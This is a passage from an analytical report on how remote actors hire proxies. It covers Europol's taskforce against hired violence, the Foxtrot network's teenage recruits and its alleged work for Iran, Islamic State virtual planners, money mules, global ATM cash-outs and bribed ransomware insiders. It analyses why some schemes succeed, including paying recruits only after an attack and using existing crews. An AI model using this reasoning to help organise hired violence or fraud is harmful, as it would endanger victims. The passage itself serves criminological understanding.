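Europol's four roles describe this kind of scheme fairly well, and the agency has used them to sort the people caught in its investigations. In April 2025 it launched the GRIMM taskforce, which now includes police from 11 countries. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the first six months, and Fudzilla breaks them down by role.

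| Role | In the Natland case | Arrests in GRIMM's first six months |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator | Whoever ordered the killing, still unidentified | 6 |
| Recruiter | "Generalen" | 84 |
| Enabler | The fixer and whoever supplied the guns and car | 40 |
| Perpetrator | Natland | 63 |

Only about a third of those arrested were perpetrators. Police investigating such schemes usually get no further than the person who carried out the attack, so this suggests that a dedicated taskforce can also reach the people who arranged it. But the taskforce caught far more recruiters than instigators. A recruiter has to contact many strangers, any of whom may show the messages to the police, while an instigator may only deal with a few people he knows.

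Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'* quotes a report that the 63 perpetrators were involved in carrying out or planning violence. Fudzilla's description of them as people whom police stopped before they could act is therefore too generous. Some of the taskforce's cases began with a completed attack. In Oosterhout in the Netherlands, for example, three people were already dead when police made their arrests. The figures therefore do not measure how many attacks GRIMM prevented.

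By the end of its first year the taskforce had made 280 arrests, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026) reports that investigators had also identified 1,417 people and more than 14,000 online accounts linked to the trade. The taskforce made 87 of these arrests in its second six months, fewer than half as many as in the first. Perhaps police had dealt with the easiest cases, or recruiters had become more careful, but two half-years are too few to tell.

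The 1,417 people include associates of suspects, and an arrest is not a conviction, so these numbers are not a count of hired attackers. They do show that the trade is much larger than the handful of murders that make international news. In August and September 2026, police caught five alleged organisers. Europol suspects one of them, a 21-year-old Swede arrested in the Spanish town of Sitges, of involvement in about 20 serious violent offences.

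### What inexperience costs

In February 2025, in a suburb of Stockholm, 18-year-old Atilla Azimov shot dead Murad Abdelkader, a 20-year-old student on his way home from work at McDonald's. Foxtrot had hired Azimov to kill somebody else. Azimov received a life sentence, according to the BBC investigation *Adolescentes recrutados para matar* (Sandford, 2026).

A month later, another recruited teenager in Stockholm opened fire from behind on a group of friends who had just left a gym. He hit one boy in the thigh and killed another, 16-year-old Rio Berg. Detectives told Rio's mother that he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026).

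Both deaths fit Europol's warning about badly informed attackers, described in the first section. A killer who grew up in the same gang conflict would probably know what his target looked like, but a teenager who accepted the job in a chat group has a photograph at best. Natland apparently still had no photograph two days after he arrived.

Experienced adults also botch contract killings. Jack Warburton, a researcher at Oxford, used closed police files to study 17 contract hits among London drug gangs. Drawing on his work, UnHerd describes such attacks as brutal, shambolic and often run from thousands of miles away. Roddy and Holt cite earlier studies in which most contract killers were amateurs. Contract killing was never a dependable professional service, though recruiting online has probably made it even less reliable.

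Gangs put up with this because the recruits cost them little. Sandford reports that Foxtrot almost never has to pay the teenagers, since police usually arrest them first. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, says that the authorities often catch them during or after the attack, in which case the gang gets the shooting without paying for it.

*Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026) explains that children under 15 are especially useful to gangs because Swedish prosecutors cannot charge them. Diamant Salihu, a Swedish journalist who has investigated Foxtrot for three years, told the BBC that the network recruits younger and younger teenagers because they do not think about getting caught.

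These schemes often fail, as the wrong victims and the arrests show, but Sandford reports about 35 killings linked to Foxtrot since 2022, along with several attacks and attempted attacks on Israeli targets. A gang that can replace every recruit it loses can keep carrying out attacks even if most of its recruits are incompetent.

### Foxtrot's work for Iran

Foxtrot's leader, Rawa Majid, fled Sweden and ran the network from Turkey before moving to Tehran. Salihu says that after Majid arrived in late 2023, he had to make a deal that let him live freely in Iran if he and his network worked for the government, whose targets might be dissidents, opposition journalists or Israelis. Police believe that Iran was behind some of Foxtrot's attacks, including one with grenades on the Israeli embassy in Copenhagen, while others came from the gang's own fights over the drug market.

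The United States imposed sanctions on Foxtrot in March 2025 and Britain followed in April, both accusing it of attacking Jewish and Israeli targets for Iran. Iran rejects the accusation. Not every Foxtrot job is for Iran. British police found no direct link to Iran in Natland's case, although headlines about him often mentioned one.

If Salihu is right, the arrangement spared Iran the work of finding recruits, smuggling guns and learning its way around Copenhagen, because a gang that had done all of this for its own purposes could do it again for a client. The teenagers need not know who the client is, so some may work for a foreign state without realising it.

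The arrangement also depends on Iran giving Majid, a wanted man, refuge in Tehran, which few clients could offer. That gives Iran a hold over him that money alone would not buy, and it lets officials deal with him in person, even though the attacks he organises take place in Scandinavia.

### Kidnapping for cryptocurrency, and The Com

Other criminals have hired attackers to rob cryptocurrency owners. In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency company Ledger, from his home and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. French police freed him. That June, Moroccan police arrested a 24-year-old in Tangier whom France suspected of organising such kidnappings from abroad.

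These crimes suit a distant organiser better than murder does in one respect, because he can see for himself whether a ransom has arrived, and cryptocurrency can go straight to him without passing through the kidnappers. But holding a prisoner takes a group of people, a vehicle and a building for hours or days, which makes it harder to carry out than a shooting. Any count of such attacks will be too low, because some victims pay and never tell the police.

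In the English-speaking world, the FBI has linked online recruitment and violence to a loose network known as The Com. *Europol Arrests Over 190 People, Disrupts Violence-as-a-Service Criminal Networks* (Apostol, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the FBI warned the public about In Real Life Com, one of three subsets it distinguishes within the network. "In Real Life" refers to the harm that members do offline.

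People in these online networks often act for reasons other than money. KrebsOnSecurity, a news site about computer crime, quotes an account of one connected network whose members extort children for sexual pleasure, for power or for the thrill of manipulating someone. Victims have attacked their siblings and killed their pets on instruction. In court records from the United States and Europe, participants are also accused of robbery, kidnapping and murder. These cases show what a remote actor can coerce a frightened child into doing, but they are poor evidence of what strangers will do for a fee.

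### Why gangs deliver and websites do not

The most important difference is whether payment comes before or after the attack. Besa Mafia's customers sent Bitcoin and then waited for a murder. Once the operator had the money, arranging a killing would only have cost him more and exposed him to a murder charge. Customers could not complain to the police, and cheating them lost him little future business because few people order more than one murder. In a gang's chat group, the teenager carries out the attack before he is paid, so the gang gets what it wanted even if it never pays him.

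Emily Wilson, a researcher at the security firm Terbium Labs, said in the New York Times report that anyone who opened a real murder-for-hire site would know that the police would flood it. A real killer would do better to avoid such sites, which leaves them to fraudsters.

The websites also had to invent their reputations, using mafia names and links to news stories about murders they had nothing to do with, whereas Foxtrot's killings are real and recruits have heard of them. Before he left Norway, Natland talked to a friend about the "Swedish Foxes" and said he was going to get a lot of money, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Teen hitman from Norway hired by Iran-backed gang that ‘targets Jews’* (2026). A gang that rarely pays should eventually lose this credibility. Perhaps Foxtrot keeps it because the recruits who could warn others are in prison, or because new recruits are too young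 to ask.

A gang can also supply the weapon. The Olive Press (2025) describes a boy hired in the Netherlands and sent to Fuengirola in southern Spain to kill a 25-year-old Dutchman. The network supplied a military-grade rifle from Paris, which three Dutch women carried across borders. The man arrested in Sitges allegedly also taught his recruits to use the firearms and explosives he gave them. The man from Ramat Gan recruited by an Iranian handler was not given weapons and was still looking for some when police caught him.

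It is harder to say how much fear contributes. A gang may know where a recruit and his family live and can use that to threaten him, whereas a website's operator has no killer to threaten. Natland told the court that he had planned to shoot himself in the foot because he feared what would happen if he refused the job. The jury did not accept that he meant to back out, and the judge found that he had passed up numerous chances to do so. His messages suggest that he was more excited than frightened. Debt could have a similar effect, since someone who owes a gang money for drugs will find it hard to turn down work. But accounts of Natland's trial mention a drug addiction and a promised fee, but no debt. Threats and debts probably matter more for recruits who live near the gang than for those it finds online.

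Finally, gangs often arrange killings for their own purposes. Much of Foxtrot's violence concerns its own drug business, so the people who arrange a murder also benefit from it, and there is no outside customer to cheat. Europol's phrase "violence-as-a-service" can obscure this by suggesting that every attack is carried out for a paying customer.

An outsider with money and no connections would therefore find it hard to repeat the gangs' success. Like them, he could promise a teenager a fee and pay only after the job was done, but he would have no guns hidden in the woods, and nobody would have heard of him. If he tried to hire a gang instead, it would probably want money upfront, which would put him in the same position as Besa Mafia's customers. When a Vice reporter asked a group called the Jabba Syndicate about a killing in Los Angeles, it quoted $15,000 within minutes, but the reporter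 couldn't tell whether the group had anyone to carry it out.

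## How often do attacks directed from afar succeed?

Nobody can calculate a success rate for Foxtrot's contracts or Russia's Telegram offers, because nobody knows how many failed. The closest thing to a measured rate comes from plots by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014. Prosecutors charge people for planning terrorist attacks that never happen, so many failed plots leave court files that researchers can count. The Islamic State relied partly on *virtual planners*, organisers who guided attackers in other countries through online messages.

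Most of their recruits believed in the cause rather than working for pay. Like Russia's ideological proxies, they were willing to take great risks before anyone recruited them, so someone who can offer only money should expect to do worse. But believers often praise the group on social media, where police are looking for them, and people who just want money don't give police that warning.

### Six successes in 57 plots

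Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, counted 57 plots that the Islamic State directed virtually between 2014 and 2020, and found that 89 percent failed, which leaves about six successes. Dass doesn't formally define failure, but he writes that most of the plots failed because security services foiled them before anyone could carry them out. Most of the successful attackers used knives or vehicles instead of explosives. Russia's recruits similarly needed less help with petrol fires than with bombs.

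With only six successes among the 57 plots, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 21 percent, even if the plots were a random sample. They are not a random sample. Refusals are mostly missing here too, which makes the rate look too high. A Minnesota man who turned down two planners in Syria, for example, ended up in court only because he lied about the contact. Some successful attacks may also be missing, which would make the rate look too low, because an attacker who dies and leaves behind an encrypted phone may be mistaken for someone who acted alone. At least two French plots looked like the work of lone attackers until investigators linked them to the planner Rachid Kassim.

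Researchers also disagree about which plots to include. Zammit's *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots* counts a plot as virtually planned only if it involved sustained online contact and nobody with a physical connection to the group, such as having trained or fought with it. By that definition, 16 of 38 plots in Europe between January 2014 and October 2016 qualify. The study it draws on, Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal's *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (2016), found online instruction in 19, but three of those involved fighters who had returned from abroad.

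In the United States, eight of 38 plots between March 2014 and March 2017 had an online component. A wider American count of 14 cases involving 19 people also includes those whom planners helped in other ways, such as with travel to join the group. Zammit first counted six plots in Australia but later dropped one because both overseas contacts turned out to be undercover police officers.

These counts show how common the method was, not how often it worked, and they don't match. The regional figures add up to 29 virtually planned plots in the West, while *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Cragin and Weil, 2018) counts only 17 over a similar period. Because sources disagree so much about which plots to include, 89 percent is best treated as a rough figure showing that most of the plots failed.

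### Can a distant planner make up for a weak recruit?

*ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, early 2017) called the method a critical terrorist innovation. The worry was that a planner in Syria could now do most of what a local terrorist network used to do, without entering the target country. *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (Zammit, 2017) describes how a would-be attacker in Melbourne received online instructions on choosing targets, preparing, staying committed and getting publicity. A juvenile in Britain was involved in that plot, so helping to guide an attack from abroad evidently did not require an experienced commander.

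Sceptics replied that planners who never meet their recruits cannot judge their competence, let alone improve it. One recruit accidentally shot himself in the leg. Another was supposed to run people over, but had no driving licence and attacked with an axe instead. In Rochester, New York, a planner encouraged Emanuel Lutchman, a mentally ill man who had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, to attack people celebrating New Year's Eve. All three of Lutchman's accomplices were working for the FBI. The same planner put a former national guardsman in Virginia in touch with a trusted contact in the United States, who was also an FBI informant.

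Stories like these are memorable partly because they are ridiculous, but most other plots failed too. Zammit's *Operation Silves* (2020) accepts the sceptics' description of many recruits and attributes the high failure rate to the difficulty of screening people and instigating attacks from afar. It also gives two deadly exceptions from 2016, a shooting in Jakarta that killed four people and the murder of a priest in Normandy.

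A more serious reply to the sceptics is that the planners were still learning. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, argue that violent groups tend to adopt a technology in four stages. They mostly fail at first, improve as the product improves, then succeed much more often, and finally face countermeasures from governments and companies. On this view, early failures are not a good reason to dismiss a method. They add that some groups never get past the first stage.

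Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues treat virtual planning as the Islamic State's breakthrough, following an earlier period in which careless recruiters got their contacts arrested. If Dass is right, though, the method still failed about nine times out of ten. They could answer that countermeasures, including the killing of leading planners, came too quickly for the method to reach its potential. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any failure can be attributed either to the group still learning or to the countermeasures.

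The best evidence that remote planners learn is a plot to bomb an Etihad flight from Sydney in July 2017, which *Operation Silves* reconstructs from court records. The planner in Syria, whom Danish journalists identified as Basil Hassan, avoided two of the usual problems. He worked through a fellow member of the group who had brothers in Sydney, rather than looking for strangers online. He also had a partly built bomb sent to the brothers, because untrained recruits usually fail to make explosives. The brothers worked on the plot for six months without Australian authorities noticing.

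They took the bomb to the airport in the luggage of a third brother, who knew nothing about it. An airline employee at check-in objected that he had too much hand luggage. One of the plotters, Khaled Khayat, lost his nerve, removed the bomb and let his brother fly without it. He then falsely told Hassan that the brother had returned the bags on his own initiative. Eleven days later a foreign intelligence service alerted Australia, and police arrested the plotters within three days. Police also tested a replica of the bomb at several airports, where security detected it every time.

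Hassan could not see what his proxy was doing or make him go through with the attack, even with a trusted family and a bomb supplied from abroad. A principal who knows his recruits only through a messaging app would have the same problem and no family ties to rely on.

### Does closer contact help?

If planners helped, attackers in contact with the Islamic State should have done better than those only inspired by it. In *By Order of the Islamic State*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Olde (2018) tested this on 50 plots in Western Europe in 2015 and 2016. Olde counted a plot as successful if the attackers launched it and killed or wounded someone, whatever happened to the attackers. Olde called a plot complex if it had at least two of these features: several participants, guns or explosives, and multiple targets.

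| Link to the Islamic State | Plots | Successful | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired: propaganda but no operational contact | 27 | 14 (52%) | 6 (22%) |
| Enabled: coaching, money or other support | 10 | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) |
| Directed: the group helped plan the attack or sent the attackers | 13 | 3 (23%) | 6 (46%) |

Plots involving closer contact succeeded less often, the opposite of what Olde had expected from the literature. But the whole drop comes from the directed plots, a category that includes plots by people whom the group had trained in person and sent to Europe. The category is also so small that two more successes would have raised its rate from 23 to 38 percent.

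The enabled plots are the closest match for virtual planning, and half of them succeeded, compared with about a tenth in Dass's count. Different years, regions and definitions may explain much of the gap, and ten plots are too few for a firm conclusion. Dass's figure deserves more weight because it covers many more cases, but a difference this large is another reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

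Cragin and Weil disagree with Olde about how well the organisation's own operations did. *Operation Silves* reports that they found virtually planned plots less likely to kill anyone than either centrally planned plots or those that attackers started themselves. But neither study found that people who received help from a distance did better than people who acted alone.

One possible reason for this is that contact exposes the plot. Planner and recruit usually have to find each other in places where police can also look, and every later message is another chance for police to intercept something or for an informant to get involved. In Olde's data, all ten directed plots that failed were discovered while the attackers were still preparing. In the United States, informants or undercover agents had reached the recruits in five of seven plots that involved a planner.

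Another reason is that organisations choose harder attacks. Almost half of the directed plots were complex, compared with about a fifth of the inspired ones, and a complex plot is easier to discover because it needs more people and more preparation. Planners may also have ended up with the recruits who were least able to act to begin with, since someone who can carry out a stabbing unaided doesn't need a coach.

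The way plots were counted may explain part of the pattern. Researchers are unlikely to find a lone sympathiser who thinks about an attack and gives up, so inspired plots look more successful than they are. Olde also classified plots as inspired by default when there was no credible evidence of a link, so a successful attack would count as inspired if nobody discovered the attacker's contacts. Exposure and ambition probably explain more of the pattern, since both fit what happened in individual cases, but 50 plots are too few to separate them.

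The kind of plot that failed most often in Olde's data also produced some of the worst attacks. Most of the people whom jihadists killed in Europe between 2014 and 2016 died in three attacks, and in two of those the Islamic State had trained and sent the attackers.

### The Crocus City Hall attack

On 22 March 2024 four gunmen shot people waiting for a rock concert at Crocus City Hall, outside Moscow, and set the building on fire. They killed 149 people and wounded more than 600, according to CBS News' *19 convicted over Moscow concert hall attack claimed by ISIS*. The Islamic State claimed the attack, and its Afghan branch, IS-K, was probably responsible.

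The Crocus attack looks at first like a hired attack on a very large scale. The gunmen were Tajik migrants, among them a taxi driver, a factory worker and a 19-year-old who worked in a barbershop. One said under interrogation that a preacher had contacted him on Telegram and offered him money. Meduza's *Punishing the Crocus perpetrators* (2026) reports that a handler called "Saifullo" allegedly promised each of them a million rubles (about $12,000). The customer in the Shishkina case allegedly offered the same sum for a single murder.

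This account may be unreliable because it comes largely from the gunmen, whom Russian security forces had brutally beaten and a court tried behind closed doors. The same testimony supports the Russian government's claim that Ukraine ordered the attack, which Ukraine denies and no other public evidence supports. Nobody has established who Saifullo is, or even that he exists. Someone may well have recruited the men on Telegram, since IS-K had used it in other plots, but the promised fee is less certain. It is also unclear how much the money mattered to them, because Saifullo reportedly first presented the attack as serving the interests of Muslims.

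The gunmen relied on more than the messages. The court convicted 15 other people as accomplices, including two for converting deactivated weapons into working ones, five for supplying weapons and ammunition and four for financing the preparations. Several said they had not known about the plan. One man claimed he had only advertised a flat for rent, and others claimed they had thought they were sending money to women and children in Palestine. If they were telling the truth, they were unwitting proxies, but the attackers still needed what they provided. Dass also links the gunmen to a wider network in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where raids turned up explosives and other weapons. A source quoted by the Russian news agency TASS said that the ringleader, Shamsidin Fariduni, had trained in Turkey.

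That makes Crocus at least a brokered attack, and if Fariduni did train with the group, Zammit's definition would exclude it from virtual planning. The same is true of another of IS-K's deadliest attacks, the bombing in Kerman, Iran, in January 2024. According to Iranian reports, one of the bombers made contact with the group through Telegram but then trained at a camp in Afghanistan. The United States had detected both plots and warned Iran and Russia beforehand. If the two governments had made better use of the warnings, both attacks might have failed.

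If Crocus did belong in Dass's count, the success rate would rise only from about 10.5 to 12 percent. But this one attack would raise the average number of deaths per plot by more than two and a half, while the median would remain zero. An estimate based only on the 89 percent failure rate would not show the effect on deaths. Most plots directed from afar harm nobody, and the total harm depends heavily on whether a rare one succeeds, usually with support from people on the ground.

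## What do online fraud and ransomware groups hire people to do?

Online fraudsters seem to use far more proxies than saboteurs or gangs do. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that police from 26 countries identified 10,759 money mules in an operation carried out in phases over three separate months of 2023. A *money mule* is someone who receives stolen money and passes it on, knowingly or not. By comparison, Europol's taskforce against hired violence made 280 arrests in its first year.

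Most of this work takes little courage or skill. A money mule may only have to make a bank transfer, and a courier to pick up a parcel. Fraud is therefore a good test of what a remote actor can get done through hired people when the task is easy.

Online fraud and ransomware groups hire people for different jobs, depending on what each group lacks. Thieves who have broken into a bank account need someone to turn the balance into cash they can spend. A fraudster with stolen card numbers can order a laptop but needs someone to take delivery of it. Ransomware crews, who lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, may need someone to get them into its network.

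### Why thieves need other people's bank accounts

If a thief moves stolen money to a bank account in his own name, the bank knows where to find him and can freeze the money if the victim complains quickly enough. If he uses a mule's account, the money arrives under someone else's name, and the mule can withdraw it or send it on before anyone notices.

The thief still has to be quick, because banks can freeze stolen transfers. An FBI team asked banks to do this in 3,900 cases in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion in those cases, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent. That rate covers only the cases the team took on. Victims reported losing almost $20.9 billion to internet crime that year, about 30 times as much as the banks froze.

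Thieves use so many mules partly because they need to move the money quickly. The FBI reports that thieves who take over a victim's account may make 50 or more transfers at the same time, to different accounts at several banks.

Europol and the banks have run an annual operation against money mules since 2016. The table combines the 2023 results with those in two European Banking Federation releases, *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and an earlier one (2021).

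| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Mules per recruiter | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 57 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 39 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 23 | 1,013 |

These figures are a poor guide to whether the trade is growing, because the operations covered different periods and countries. Police in these operations found dozens of mules for each recruiter, whereas Europol's taskforce against hired violence arrested more recruiters than perpetrators in its first six months. Mule recruiters may be better at hiding, or one person may be able to manage many more mules than gunmen, since mules need little persuasion and no weapons or getaway cars.

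Police arrested only about one person for every ten money mules they identified in 2021 and 2023. One likely reason is that many mules did not know they were moving stolen money. In March 2025, for example, a homebuyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving an email that seemed to come from a title company. The account's owner was also a fraud victim. Someone had convinced him that he had been overpaid and told him to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen.

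A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank recognised the problem and warned the city's bank, which recalled the money. The fraudsters had apparently either not realised that they had lost the account or had no other that could take such a large sum. The unwitting mule had been useful to them only briefly, and they lost the $6 million by continuing to rely on him.

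Some mules do not move the money themselves. According to a recent judgment published by the Courts of Japan, members of a ring sold access to their own bank accounts in April 2025. One of them, at or near home, sent a PIN and an online banking password over Telegram to a buyer whom the court could not identify. This is about as remote as a scheme can be, because the buyer needed only an account that had already passed the bank's *know-your-customer* (KYC) check, which confirms a person's identity before the bank serves them. A defendant in the case received five years in prison.

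Cryptocurrency has made mules less important at this first stage, so the number of mules is a poor guide to the amount of fraud. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses, more than half of the total. If a victim sends cryptocurrency straight to a fraudster, the fraudster doesn't need a mule's bank account to receive it. He may still need one later to turn the coins into ordinary money.

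### Emptying cash machines in 24 countries at once

Fraud groups can transfer money between accounts remotely, but they need someone at a cash machine to withdraw it. In what US prosecutors call "unlimited operations", hackers broke into companies that process payments for prepaid debit cards and removed the withdrawal limits on a few accounts. They then sent the card data to crews around the world, who withdrew cash until the bank noticed.

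Ercan Findikoglu, a Turkish hacker, organised three of these thefts between 2011 and 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of Global Cybercrime Campaigns Pleads Guilty To Computer Intrusion*. Scientific American's *Hackers indicted for 12-hour ATM attack that netted $9 million* describes an earlier theft of this kind, from more than 2,100 ATMs in at least 280 cities. The table compares Findikoglu's thefts with two later ones, using a judgment published by the Courts of Japan (2022) and an expert panel's report to the United Nations (2019).

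| Date | Source of the money | Where | Withdrawals | Time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2011 | Prepaid cards | At least 18 countries | About 15,000 | Two days | $10 million |
| 22 December 2012 | RAKBANK, United Arab Emirates | About 20 countries | More than 4,500 | One day | $5 million |
| 19–20 February 2013 | Bank of Muscat, Oman | 24 countries | About 36,000 | About 10 hours | $40 million |
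| 15 May 2016 | A South African bank | Four Japanese prefectures | 958 | Under two and a half hours | ¥95.9 million (about $880,000) |
| August 2018 | Cosmos Bank, India | 28 countries | More than 14,000 | A weekend | $13.5 million, including a bank transfer |

The December 2012 theft had more people acting at the same time than any other scheme in this record, but almost certainly fewer than the 5,000 "cashers" reported in an Associated Press story carried by Federal Times. Prosecutors counted only a little over 4,500 withdrawals, and a single crew in New York made about 750 of them.

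The same crew's record suggests that the real number of cashers was in the hundreds rather than the thousands. In February 2013 the crew made nearly 3,000 withdrawals, about a twelfth of the worldwide total, and Dark Reading reports that 13 New York cashers pleaded guilty. If those 13 made all of the crew's withdrawals, and cashers elsewhere made as many each, about 160 people could have withdrawn the cash across 24 countries. The true figure was probably higher, since police may have missed some of the crew.

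Findikoglu did not find these people by advertising either. The hackers sent the card data to "trusted associates", each of whom ran a team, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*. All seven people arrested in the New York case lived in the same suburb, Yonkers, and six were in their early twenties. Their alleged leader, Alberto Yusi Lajud-Peña, was 23. The crew members knew one another, though most of them probably did not know Findikoglu. This was a brokered scheme by the definitions used here, and it depended on a reliable person in each of about two dozen countries.

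The hackers could check what their crews had done because Findikoglu still had access to the card companies' networks. He could watch each withdrawal as it happened and work out what each crew owed him. Collecting his share was more cumbersome. The crews wired it or delivered it to associates in Turkey, Romania and Ukraine.

Someone deposited nearly $150,000 of the New York takings at a bank branch in Miami, in 7,491 twenty-dollar bills. The crew also bought watches and cars, which the authorities later seized. Lajud-Peña was reportedly murdered in the Dominican Republic in April 2013, two weeks before prosecutors announced the charges.

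Findikoglu himself remained free until December 2013, when he travelled to Germany and police arrested him at the request of the United States. A judge sentenced him to eight years in prison and ordered him to repay just over $55 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2017).

### Inside the Japanese operation

The 2016 ATM thefts in Japan took ¥1.8 billion from some 1,700 machines and reportedly involved more than 100 people, according to ARY News' *Four more Japanese caught over ATM heist* (2016). Inquirer's *Japanese banks lose $16M through fake ATM cards* adds that the withdrawals took only a few hours and spanned 17 prefectures. The card data came from Standard Bank in South Africa, which told TechCentral that it expected to lose 300 million rand.

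Two trials in Fukuoka dealt with about a twentieth of that money. According to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan (2020), orders went from a ringleader through his right-hand man to a middleman, who had one organiser in Kyushu, in the south-west, and another in Chiba, near Tokyo. The organisers and their team leaders hired people who wanted quick money. The recruits learned how to use the forged cards only just before they started.

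Most of the work between the ringleader and the cash machines was physical. A group of men forged the cards in a flat in Tokyo. One proxy flew about 100 of the cards to Fukuoka and brought the cash back to Tokyo. During the withdrawals, some of the bosses gathered at a gang member's home to give instructions by phone. They were in the same country as their proxies, and several belonged to the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups. The court accepted that somebody else was behind the operation as a whole. One gang member had told prosecutors that this was a person from Yokohama, whose name is left out of the published judgment.

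The ringleader and the middleman had earlier gone to Hong Kong in 2015 for a similar theft that never took place, and a second plan collapsed in April 2016 when a hacker backed out. The successful theft started a week late, and even then it was delayed by more than an hour, apparently because someone had tried to withdraw money too early. Looking only at the final theft would make such operations seem much smoother than they are.

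The ringleader received 13 years in prison and his right-hand man received 12. Findikoglu received a shorter sentence than either man, for thefts worth about three times the national total.

### The Cosmos Bank theft

The 2018 theft from Cosmos Bank in Pune, India, was wider but again needed crews on the ground. The UN panel attributed it to North Korea, which was under heavy sanctions and had few people abroad whom it could openly use. North Korea still somehow arranged for people in 28 countries to collect cash within a weekend, and apparently managed this more than once. 38 North (2019), a website that follows North Korea, describes an attack in which hackers took over a country's entire cash machine network and had 10,000 payments made to people in more than 20 countries within five hours.

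The panel did not establish how North Korea found these people. The prepaid card thefts suggest that it used existing criminal crews, since recruiting and equipping strangers in 28 countries would have been extremely difficult, but that is an inference.

Most of the money was withdrawn from cash machines. Deccan Herald reports 780 million rupees in withdrawals abroad, 25 million in withdrawals in India and 139 million in a transfer to a bank in Hong Kong. Police recovered about 41 percent of the transfer. That risk is why thieves go to so much trouble to get cash, which cannot be recalled once hundreds of people have carried it away.

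Outlook India's *Pune Court Convicts 11 Accused In Cosmos Bank Cyber Fraud Case* reports that police arrested at least 18 people in India, mainly mules. The court sentenced nine of them to four years and two others to three years. None of the 11 had planned the theft, and they probably handled only a small part of it, since about 3 percent of the cash came from ATMs in India.

### Parcels, cheques and gold

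Someone who steals card details usually can't withdraw cash with them, because he doesn't have the PIN. He can buy goods online instead, but an order sent straight to him would give away his address, and many shops are suspicious of foreign deliveries. Reshipping networks solve this by hiring people to receive parcels at home and post them on, usually abroad. Most of these people think they have found an ordinary job working from home.

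In the 2015 study *Drops for Stuff*, Shuang Hao and colleagues analysed records from several websites that managed these workers, whom the criminals call "drops". One operation had sent nearly 6,000 packages in nine months and was earning more than $7.3 million a year. Hao's team estimated that the whole trade brought in $1.8 billion a year, but they extrapolated that figure from a few sites, and it is now more than a decade old.

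The sites promised a monthly salary but typically dropped each worker after about 30 days, shortly before the first payday, so workers generally received nothing. RUSI's participants described saboteurs going unpaid too, but these sites made it a routine. They can do this because workers don't know who employs them and another applicant will soon answer the same advert.

More recent figures are harder to interpret because the FBI's category of employment fraud covers both people who launder money or goods in what they believe is a real job and people who lose money to a fake employer. Complaints in this category rose from 15,443 in 2023 to 24,688 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $70 million to $363 million. Reshippers often lose only their time, so the increase in losses probably has more to do with the second group.

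Couriers collect cash or gold from fraud victims. The victim is typically an older person. A caller convinces them that hackers are after their savings or that a government agency is investigating them, and says the money will be safe if they withdraw it and hand it to an official. Many of the callers work from offices in India, where the FBI supported about 175 arrests in 2025, so they need someone in the United States to pick up the cash or gold.

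The FBI received only about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, but the losses came to $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint. The average for technical support fraud in general was roughly $45,000. The courier figure may be higher because fraudsters reserve couriers for the richest victims, since each collection exposes the courier to arrest. People who lose large amounts of gold may also be more likely to report it.

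This is much riskier for the proxy than forwarding parcels, because a courier has to meet the victim, who may have called the police. Some couriers also don't know what they are collecting. In 2024, fraudsters who had threatened an 81-year-old man in Ohio over the phone sent a ride-hailing driver to his house for a parcel, and he shot the driver dead.

Other groups have victims post the money instead of sending someone to their door. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Defendants Sentenced to Prison for Their Participation in Transnational Telemarketing Scheme* describes callers who told people that their money would be safe from hackers if they sent cheques. The fraud cost victims more than $12 million, and seven people went to prison for laundering the proceeds. The department prosecuted another American group for laundering money over about six months in 2023 from a similar fraud,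 which investigators call the "phantom hacker" scam. The callers are often abroad when such cases come to court, so American judges mostly sentence the people who handled the money.

### Can ransomware crews buy an insider?

Ransomware crews usually break in from outside, using stolen passwords or flaws in software. They can avoid this by hiring an employee to install a program or hand over a login. Only the few people with access to a particular network can do this job, so a crew can't hire just anyone who answers an advert.

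In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov used WhatsApp to contact an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory. He then flew to the United States and met the employee several times. According to US prosecutors, he offered the employee $1 million to install malware on the company's network, so that his associates could steal data and threaten to publish it. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. Agents recorded later conversations and arrested Kriuchkov in August. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to time served.

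The attempt failed because the employee was honest, but an arrest was possible only because Kriuchkov traveled to make the offer. His associates evidently thought an offer this large needed a face-to-face meeting, so they sent him in person, which exposed him to the risk of prison.

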